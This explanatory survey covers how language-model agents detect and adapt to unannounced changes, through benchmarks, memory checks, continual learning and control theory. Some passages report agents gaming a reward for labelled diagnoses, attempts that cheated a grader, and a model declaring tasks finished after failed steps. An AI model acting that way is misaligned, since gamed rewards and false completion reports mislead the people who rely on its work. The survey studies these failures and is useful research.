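Extra evidence generally helped, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.9 points lower when earlier cases stayed visible. It made 17 probes per episode instead of 42 and almost never repeated an old probe after the rule changed, so it may have relied on cases that followed the old rule.

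Across the eight models, those that probed more generally scored higher, but stronger models may both explore more and reason better, so the probing may not have caused the higher scores. The forced-probing runs, a more direct test, raised the average from 43 probes per episode to 63. Calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, a drop that could be due to chance, and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models choose uninformative probes, but they did not measure the probes' quality directly.

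One way an agent can detect a change is to repeat an old probe, since a different result for the same case is clear evidence of a change. A given model tended to recognise changes better in episodes where it repeated more probes. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised less of what had changed than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it repeated 16 probes per episode compared with Gemini's 10.

In 36% of episodes, the agent gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change. Across all models, agents identified 33.5% of the factor replacements but only 10.8% of the reversals.

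A factory-scheduling episode shows that an agent can miss a reversal even when it has the evidence for it. At first, falling output on a production line called for a stronger intervention, but after the change, rising output called for one instead. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in the output trend, and the results favoured stronger action when output was rising. It correctly identified the new factor but still reported that falling output called for stronger action. In one case with sharply falling output, it chose the strongest action and earned −0.33, when the best action would have earned 0.5.

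The rules in AdaExploreBench are artificial, and the task is easier than running a shop in several ways. The agent has a list of possible rule types, its probes carry no penalty and return exact results, and each episode contains one abrupt change. A shop agent has to pay for its experiments and gets noisy results late. Most of the eight models are small or fast versions, so 67.3% is not an upper limit for current systems. The standard setting is harder than real work in one respect, because it hides earlier cases, while a shop agent can normally keep its records of them. The runs with earlier cases visible are closer to a shop in this respect, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best score in them, 70.3%.

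## Revising the plan and updating the agent after a change

Suppose a wholesaler's website starts quoting prices per bottle instead of per case. A shop agent first has to come across evidence of the change, such as an unusually large bill. It then has to diagnose the cause, revise its orders, and remember what it learned so that it doesn't repeat the mistake next week. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and fixing one may not help with the others.

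### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested the first three steps with AGNI, a system that takes a task an agent can already solve and changes the environment so that the usual solution stops working. The agent is not told about the change. It works in a terminal, where it types commands to handle files, install software and start programs.

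In one task, the agent must pack two log files into an archive under their plain names. In the altered version, a hidden setting makes the archiving program add a folder name to the front of each file name. In two attempts by GPT-5.4-mini, the archive first came out with the wrong names. In the first attempt, the model identified an inherited setting as a possible cause, switched it off, rebuilt the archive and checked the result. In the second, it repeated the same command and stopped without fixing the names.

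AGNI builds each pair of original and altered tasks as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instructions don't guarantee. These can concern what the agent will find, which tools work, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
3. AGNI edits the environment to break one assumption. The instructions and the automatic grader's success criterion stay the same.
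4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.
5. GPT-5.5 reads the new attempts step by step. AGNI rejects the task if any attempt passed without adapting to the change, or if any tried to cheat the grader.

Without the fourth step, a change might leave the usual solution working or make the task impossible. The changes also affected models other than GPT-5.5. On each task set, every model encountered the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of its attempts.

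The final test has 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2), three collections of terminal tasks. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table shows their success rates in percent on the original tasks, then on the altered ones. The difference is the *adaptation gap*.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
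| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

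Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much its score would fall. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points lower on the altered ones.

A gap in percentage points can also make a weak model look adaptable, because a model that solves few tasks has few successes to lose. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 both lost about 22 points, which was 23% of GPT-5.5's successes and 68% of Mistral-Large-3's.

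GPT-5.5's scores are not fully comparable with the others, because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved in both versions. The gaps also can't be used to predict the damage from a typical software update, because Singh and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a range of difficulty, and every change affected something that a known solution relied on. However, a GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes as plausible in real systems, scoring them 4 or 5 out of 5.

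### Where attempts fail

For the Endless Terminals tasks, Singh and colleagues also wrote instructions that described the exact change but not how to deal with it. These instructions closed 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, although a warning also keeps the agent from wasting turns on an approach that can't work.

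Even without the warning, the agents had usually encountered evidence of the change. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was unexpected in 80.6% of its attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and found a working revision in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%, with its largest drop at diagnosis. Models in AdaExploreBench similarly often missed what had changed in a hidden rule, even when they had the evidence.

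Agents that failed to adapt often kept trying the same approach or gave up. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished straight after a failed or partial step in 31% of attempts.

Revisions also worked better after a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the attempts in which it diagnosed the change and then revised its approach, but only 20% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. Diagnosis may not have caused this difference, because simple changes are easier both to diagnose and to fix. The GPT-5.5 judge that labelled the attempts also had access to the pass/fail results, which may have influenced its labels.

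Some changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent must count the lines containing "ERROR" in a set of logs. The altered version stores the logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 identified the zero counts as suspicious, but it ran similar searches again and reported that there were no errors.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its success rate on the altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium and scored 3.9 points lower at high.

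### Training agents to adapt

Before deployment, developers can also train agents to adapt to changes. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely. In some runs, half of the tasks were altered versions of the other half. The table gives success rates in percent on the Endless Terminals test.

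| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half altered tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| GRPO, half altered tasks, labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary GRPO training mostly taught the model to solve tasks in their usual environment, so the gap between its success there and in changed environments widened. Adding altered tasks to the training nearly tripled success in changed environments without lowering it on the original tasks. Requiring the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying improved results further.

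ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output, achieved nearly as much on altered tasks without training on any. Knowing how an environment normally responds may help an agent recover when something breaks.

Singh and colleagues also tried to reward adaptive behaviour directly. In one version, the model earned a reward for attempting a new fix after a command labelled as a diagnosis or revision. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after a failure in 88.2% of cases, up from 31.5%, but its success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, so the model could earn it with a wrong diagnosis.

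AGNI generated the altered tasks for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning the kinds of change it tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source, GRPO with altered tasks raised success under change only from 2.7% to 5.0%. All of these tests involve a single change in a short task, and each attempt starts afresh, so they don't cover the fourth step, in which an agent keeps what it has learned.

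### Keeping lessons in context or in weights

An agent can keep a lesson in its context window, in notes that software retrieves when they seem relevant, or in its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the context window with the weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks across four environments, with a series of related tasks in each. The model repaired one software library, managed files through a set of apps, took measurements in a simulated laboratory and corrected queries to one database. The researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it, so a higher score had to come from earlier tasks.

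To update the agent through its context, the researchers placed records of past attempts in the context window. To update its weights, they used either GRPO or SDPO, a self-distillation method. SDPO trains the model to match the predictions it makes when it is also shown a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The table shows mean success rates in percent over five task orders, using the context method with the highest overall average.

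| What the agent learned from | Software | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

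This context method kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once its allowance was full. It raised mean success by 20.6 points without changing any weights. GRPO added another 2.2 points, which could be chance, since the standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO's largest gain was 6.3 points, with a context method that also kept failed attempts, and it improved success in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. With another method that kept failed attempts, GRPO added only 1.1 points.

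Context did less well on the database tasks, where GRPO alone scored slightly higher. That series had 44 tasks, twice as many as each of the others, so weight updates might do relatively better in longer runs. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only one small model and leave open whether a different model or longer series would change the result.

Records of past attempts made the agent faster but less careful. It consulted the apps' documentation less and less, because the records already showed how to use the apps. It also increasingly submitted database fixes without running any test queries. In one file-app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. It requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted without checking. Combining context with GRPO restored much of the checking while keeping documentation lookups low. Mirtaheri and colleagues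 did not test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

This method would be hard to use in a shop. The model made 16 attempts in parallel, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and got feedback on every one. A shop agent can place a given order only once and may wait weeks to learn whether it was a good one. The four environments also kept the same rules throughout, so what the model learned stayed true. When tools can change, a learned habit such as skipping the documentation saves time only until they do.

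### When notes go out of date

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested what happens when a fact changes but an agent's note about it does not. Their agent repeated each task six times in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. After the third run, the researchers changed a fact that determined the right answer or action, such as who owned a phone number, without telling the agent. In comparison runs, nothing was changed. The table shows success rates in the last three runs of 700 tasks.

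| Memory | No change | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Notes used without checking | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Notes checked before use | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Notes helped the agent while the facts stayed the same but led to serious errors once the facts changed. The agent repeated the old answer after the change in all 1,260 question-answering runs where it had learned that answer. In 143 of 849 runs that called for an action, it acted on the wrong target, for example by paying a stranger, compared with once when it had no memory.

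The remedy is to store each conclusion with the facts that support it. For example, a note about a payment records who owned the phone number and which account belonged to that person. Before the agent reuses the note, software looks up those facts again. If any have changed, the agent solves the task from scratch. After a change, each success cost 25.7% less with this method than with no memory, because the agent could reuse new notes that passed the check.

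The altered runs are a worst case in which every task has changed. Interpolating between the table's two columns shows that unchecked notes give more successes than no memory as long as fewer than about 18% of tasks have changed, and that checked notes give more than unchecked ones once about 5% have. These thresholds weight all failures equally, although a payment to a stranger usually does more harm than an unfinished task. If such errors are given more weight, checking becomes worthwhile at a smaller share of changed tasks.

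Someone has to decide what to check, and Ren and Zhang wrote the checks by hand for most of these tasks. When the model wrote its own for 29 unfamiliar types of task, success after a change was 55.9%, about the same as the 55.2% without memory, though at a lower cost. A check can also miss changes outside the facts it covers. For example, if the check for a note about the most-played song covers only the top three, it will miss a song that jumps from tenth place to first.

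*PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can match the task perfectly, so a better search through the notes doesn't solve this problem. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicts old, and found that they could recognise an outdated memory and still not apply the updated belief.

### The case for learning after deployment

Most developers train an agent, fix its weights and retrain it when its performance declines. Behdin and colleagues argue that reinforcement-learning agents should never stop learning if their environment is too complex to master and they still receive a reward signal while in use. They exclude cases such as a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn. In other cases, they expect an agent with fixed weights to get worse because of the four sources of change mentioned earlier: the agent's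 own actions, outside events, new goals and situations its training never covered.

Evidence for updating a deployed system from its own results comes from two businesses. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' responses and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. One update made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's matching system, which learns from completed rides, brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

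Both systems get quick, plentiful and fairly clear feedback. A shop agent that places ten orders a week would need about 770,000 years to collect as many results as Cursor Tab gets in a day. The shop agent's feedback can also be misleading, for example when a supplier delivers on time but sends the wrong goods. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that designers can trust.

They also accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning. But they object that people usually decide when to retrain, so performance falls until somebody steps in. The dispute is therefore partly about who decides when the agent changes. Cursor Tab shows that a company can update a model many times a day while its staff still control the releases.

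### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a neural network on new data can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, so a weight update that helps with one task can harm another. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, SDPO alone cut success in the file apps from 57.7% to 44.8%, even though the agent was practising on those apps.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues (2024) used simple image-recognition problems to show that this loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable weights),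 not counting those that represent individual tokens.

They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Most models at first learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually, every model became slower. The decline began roughly at language block number

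T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. By this formula, the decline in a model with a billion parameters would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so changing data is not the only cause of the decline. One of them did take longer to fall below its starting level, at 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several internal changes that accompany the decline, but none fully explained it. Suggested remedies include limiting the growth of weights and resetting inactive parts of the network.

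At 10 million training tokens a day, a single shop agent would need almost 500 years to reach the threshold of 1.8 trillion. A service with 400 million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens per request, could produce that much text in five days. Both comparisons extrapolate from a formula for small models trained from scratch. A deployed agent has already been trained extensively, and reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks may affect it differently.

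When an agent sees only part of its environment, it is harder to tell why it has stopped learning. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that gather mushrooms in a grid world and see only the area around them. Agents without memory lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Methods designed to prevent this helped somewhat, but giving the agents a memory of what they had seen helped more. A simple search program still did better than the agents with memory. An agent that seems unable to learn may therefore lack information about its surroundings.

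### An updated agent is not the one that was tested

A developer who has tested an agent knows how that version behaves, but updating its weights to teach it something new may also change unrelated behaviour. An agent updated every two hours would therefore need twelve rounds of testing a day, and even a 400-task sample costs hundreds of dollars or more to run.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed agent is not safe either, because its test results also become outdated as the world changes. They recommend monitoring the agent continuously, comparing versions in use and keeping a fallback policy ready. Lyft alternated between its old and new matching systems to compare them before releasing the new one worldwide. These measures reduce the risk of a bad update but can't undo harm that occurs before somebody notices it. Behdin and colleagues also don't show that frequent updates are safer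 than occasional, fully tested ones.

Notes change an agent's behaviour too, as the payments to strangers show. But a person can read a note, delete it or restore yesterday's version without affecting anything else. A weight update mixes the new lesson into the rest of the model, where it's much harder to inspect. A developer can undo it only by returning to an earlier copy of the model, which also removes every other lesson learned since.

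### Whether pretraining and context are enough

Some researchers doubt that agents need to change their weights after deployment. According to *Ingest*'s summary of an interview with him, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that broad training combined with a context of a million tokens may make continual learning unnecessary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Large context windows, good retrieval and software that manages the context might serve the same purpose as continual learning.

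Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues supports the first view for short series of tasks, since context produced most of the gain. The AGNI results also suggest that developers could train the general skill of adapting into the model's weights beforehand, test that model, and keep facts about a particular shop in notes that the agent checks before use. None of these studies tested that combination over a long run.

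An agent that adds 30,000 tokens of records a day fills a million-token context window in 33 days, and 180 days of records would take 5.4 million tokens. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold per year, so windows that large may be available soon, but it warns that using them could be slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms. A larger window would also hold more outdated text, and the agent would still have to work out which parts remain true.

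## What feedback control can and cannot guarantee

An agent can sometimes cope with a change without working out what changed. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever a room is too cold, whether someone has opened a window or the night is colder than forecast. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle that uses measured results to correct the next action. Engineers can use control theory, the study of such loops, to prove that some keep errors small and others cannot.

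### Correcting an unknown disturbance

Suppose a shop wants 100 units of a product in stock and normally sells 20 a day. Every evening, the agent orders 20 units plus half of any shortfall that those 20 would leave, and the goods arrive overnight. Then a competitor closes, and sales rise to 25 a day. An agent that always ordered 20 would run out of stock within 20 days. With feedback, the shortfall is 5, 7.5 and 8.75 units on the first three evenings and levels off at 10. Half of that is 5 units, so the agent covers the extra sales without needing to know about the competitor.

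The last 10 units of shortfall remain because the agent orders extra only while it is short. It can remove them by keeping a running correction, which it raises each day by a tenth of the shortfall and adds to the order. The shortfall then falls to zero as the correction settles at 5, the extra daily demand. But if sales kept rising by one unit every day, the correction would always lag, and the shortfall would settle at 10 again. To remove that shortfall, the agent would also need a running record of the trend.

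The *internal model principle* generalises this. To cancel a class of disturbances completely, a controller must contain a part that can generate every disturbance in that class. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version for linear systems in the mid-1970s, according to *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*. A single stored number can reproduce a constant disturbance, but reproducing a weekly sales pattern requires a part whose output repeats every seven days. In a language-model agent, a note such as "Saturday sales are double" might fill that role.

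The internal model principle covers disturbances that persist, since the others die out anyway. It also requires the cancellation to keep working when the system differs slightly from its design. Some such condition is necessary, because a device whose output is always zero trivially cancels every disturbance without modelling any. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes one assumption in a later derivation, by Hepburn and Wonham, as hard to motivate. The principle therefore does not prove that every successful agent contains a model of its world.

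Feedback also corrects only the quantity it measures. A thermostat mounted beside a radiator leaves the rest of the room cold. If the stock count includes damaged goods, the shop agent will hold the count at 100 while the number of saleable units falls.

### Why delay limits the size of corrections

Now suppose that goods take three extra days to arrive. Ordering half the shortfall every evening worked with overnight delivery, but now it makes the error grow. If a large one-off sale leaves the shop 40 units short, the agent keeps ordering to fill a gap that its earlier orders will cover once they arrive. The shop goes from 40 units short to 50 too many, then to 60 short, then to 71 too many.

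Let e(t) be the error at step t. If each step corrects a fraction k of the error from d steps ago, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−d).

The largest safe k follows from the borderline case, in which the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking:

1. Write the swing as e(t) = z^t, where z is a complex number of size 1 that turns by an angle ω at each step. Substituting this into the equation gives z − 1 = −k × z^(−d).
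2. The two sides must have the same size, so 2 sin(ω/2) = k.
3. They must also point in the same direction, so π/2 + ω/2 = π − dω, which gives ω = π/(2d + 1).
4. Combining the two results gives k = 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

The loop is stable only when k is between zero and this limit. Near the limit it settles slowly, so a designer would choose a much smaller k. The table also shows the k that settles fastest and the share of the remaining error that each step eventually removes at that k.

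| Delay in steps (d) | Limit on k | Fastest-settling k | Error removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 5% |

Every source of delay counts, including the time it takes to detect a change. If the shop's owner took a week to approve each order, the limit on k would fall from 2 to about 0.21. Human checks can therefore make a loop unstable if the agent keeps making corrections as large as before.

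An agent with a good model of the delay can do better by subtracting goods already on their way from the shortfall before ordering, which returns the limit on k to 2. This depends on an accurate record of open orders, and a language-model agent may lose track of an order when it summarises its context. The subtraction also doesn't make goods arrive sooner. If sales rise by 5 units a day, the shortfall still reaches 20 before the first extra goods arrive, compared with 5 under overnight delivery.

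### How much information the loop needs

Some errors grow unless the controller acts. Suppose an error grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and the controller can locate it only to within a range 10 units wide. After one step, the range is 15 units wide. One bit of information, the answer to a well-chosen yes/no question, halves the range to 7.5. With R bits per step, the width changes by a factor of 1.5/2^R, so the controller can keep the error bounded only if R is at least log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58.

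The range widens 7.6-fold every five steps, and a three-bit report divides it by eight, so one report every five steps is just enough to keep it from growing. With two-bit reports, which divide it by four, the range would nearly double every five steps.

This is a simple case of the *data-rate theorem*. If a linear system has several independent errors, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors above 1, so errors that shrink on their own add nothing. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with more general versions, and credits Nair and Evans, among others, with versions for systems with random noise.

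The theorem limits every controller, so a more intelligent one can't make up for missing information. A long report helps only to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the error. In the supplier example, the result of one order provides only about 0.04 bits of information about the supplier's condition, even when the agent considers both conditions equally likely. Providing 0.58 bits would take about 15 such results.

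### Suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

A feedback loop can have enough information and still make some disturbances worse. In the shop with overnight delivery, the agent orders half of any shortfall. Suppose that without corrections, the stock would alternate daily between 3 units too many and 3 too few. The agent's corrections arrive a day late, after the error has reversed, so they widen the swing to 4 units each way. But the same rule reduces a swing that repeats every 60 days by about 80%.

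*Bode's integral* shows that no linear controller can avoid this trade-off. For each disturbance frequency, let S be the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If corrections take at least one step to have an effect, the average of log S over all frequencies cannot be negative. Reducing the error at some frequencies (S below 1) therefore requires amplifying it at others (S above 1). If the uncontrolled error grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the average of log₂ S must be at least 0.58, the same number as in the data-rate theorem.

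Amplification does little harm at frequencies with few disturbances. For example, an agent running a shop can safely react less to daily fluctuations and more to monthly trends if it knows which ones matter. But if the environment drifts, disturbances can shift to the frequencies that the loop amplifies.

### Controllers that estimate the system they control

All these loops use a fixed rule. In *adaptive control*, the controller also estimates unknown properties of the system and adjusts its rule as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces its early development to autopilots for fast aircraft, which fly through conditions too varied for one fixed setting.

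An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, compares the system's output with the desired output and changes each setting in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers soon found that it could become unstable, especially when there was a long enough delay between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. From the 1960s, theorists designed adjustment rules around a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that can be shown never to increase, which keeps the errors bounded.

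These proofs assume that the designer knows the form of the equations and is uncertain only about some numbers in them, called parameters. The standard proofs of the late 1970s also required the designer to know a limit on the system's complexity and how gradually its output responds to an input.

Stability doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right. Suppose daily sales equal a − b × price, and an agent running a shop always charges 10 and sells 20 units a day. These records fit a = 70 and b = 5, but also a = 30 and b = 1. At a price of 12, the first pair predicts 10 sales and the second predicts 18. The agent can't tell which pair is right until it changes the price. Control theorists call the requirement for sufficiently varied inputs *persistent excitation*. The inputs have to keep varying because the parameters may change later.

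Good control makes it harder to estimate how a system behaves, because a well-controlled system hardly varies. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Alexander Feldbaum with identifying this conflict around 1960. His "dual control" combines probing, which improves the estimates, with caution, which keeps the system steady. Forced exploration in bandit problems involves the same trade-off.

### Failure from what the model leaves out

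In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when the equations assumed in designing a controller are slightly wrong. They designed an adaptive controller for a simple system with one slow response, then simulated it on a system that also had a small, fast response. The fast response died out about 15 times faster than the slow one, so an engineer might reasonably have ignored it.

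| Target for the output | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus a fast wave (16.1 radians per second) | None | Unstable |
| Constant plus a slower wave (8 radians per second) | None | Stable |
| Constant | Small fast wave | Unstable |
| Constant | Small slower wave | Seemed to settle, then became unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Settled for a long time, then became unstable |

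The neglected response delays the fast wave by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds the result to the controller's settings. In the last two failures, a lasting disturbance appears in both the error and the signal, so their product has a non-zero average and one setting keeps drifting. Eventually, the corrections become strong enough to set off the neglected response.

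Making the disturbance smaller only postpones the instability. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause failure. A test can therefore end with the output looking steady while a hidden setting is still drifting towards failure. A fixed linear controller does not have this weakness, because disturbances do not affect its stability.

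Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published algorithms could not be used with confidence on systems with unmodelled behaviour. They recommended guaranteed backup controllers or other "safety nets". Varied inputs can counteract the drift, but the system may then tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring whether the inputs are informative and, when they are not, adding variation or switching adaptation off.

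Later designs also limit how far the settings can move. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that such limits keep the system bounded in cases like Rohrs's example. The proof covers only a specified class of unmodelled behaviour, so the designer must still know something about what the model omits.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at over six times the speed of sound. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its *gain*, the strength of its corrections, until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, then held it there. The system flew 65 times, was reliable and kept handling almost the same in very different conditions. But pilot commands could reduce the gain at bad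 moments, and excessive gain sometimes caused growing oscillations when parts of the system reached their limits.

On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to electrical arcing in an experiment on the wing, which disturbed the aircraft's systems a minute after launch. The adaptive controller did not start the accident. An instrument that displayed different information in different modes probably misled Adams, and ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin.

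Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the MH-96 when Adams changed to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by abandoning the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

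Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the accident and found that a modern adaptive controller would have recovered. They assumed that the electrical fault amounted to a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Unlike the real aircraft, their simulated one never left the spin. The simulation supports the newer design for that kind of failure, but it doesn't establish that the design would have saved Adams.

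### Language-model agents as control loops

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the model as one part of a loop and the *harness*, the software around it, as the controller. The harness determines which results reach the model and when to retry or stop. The paper argues that a better model causes fewer problems but doesn't improve the response to them, which depends on the harness.

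The first half of the argument is sound, since a model can't correct an error that the harness never shows it. The second half is too strong, because the response also depends on the model's own reasoning. In the AGNI experiments, GPT-5.5 diagnosed unannounced changes much more often than Grok-4.20 did.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an agent that can change its own settings, switch strategies, call slow tools and revise its goals. Each of these abilities may be safe alone, but all of them use up the same safety margin. If errors die out at rate γ while everything is held fixed, the loop is stable when

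γ > A + G + D + (ln ν)/T.

Here A, G and D are the penalties due to adaptation, changing goals and delay. T is the average time between changes of strategy, and ν is the largest factor by which one change can increase the measure of error. A similar term covers changes to the agent's workflow.

Suppose γ is 0.5 per day and a change of strategy can double the measure of error. If nothing else uses up the margin, the agent must keep each strategy for at least 1.4 days on average. If adaptation and delay together use up 0.3 per day of the margin, the minimum rises to 3.5 days. An agent that always switches to whatever looks best can therefore make its loop unstable, even if every strategy would work on its own. Eslami and Yu recommend *hysteresis*, switching only when the evidence passes a set threshold.

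In a test on a small simulated system with two controllers, the formula predicted that the system would be stable if the controllers ran for an average of more than 1.30 seconds between switches. The boundary in the simulation was about 1.2 seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable.

Nobody knows most of the numbers in this formula for a language-model agent, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that they may be difficult to determine. Their analysis also leaves out misread instructions. A small change in wording might cause a large change in an agent's action, so measurements from past runs do not reliably limit how it could behave in the next one. The theorems show what to measure and reduce, above all delay, missing information and unmodelled behaviour, but they cannot guarantee that a particular agent will remain stable.

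Control theory's limits on what is possible carry over to autonomous agents better than its guarantees do. If an error grows faster than information about it arrives, replacing the controller with a language model won't help. The exact formulas apply to linear systems, though, and a shop is not linear. For nonlinear systems, keeping the state near a target and keeping it bounded from any starting point have different requirements.

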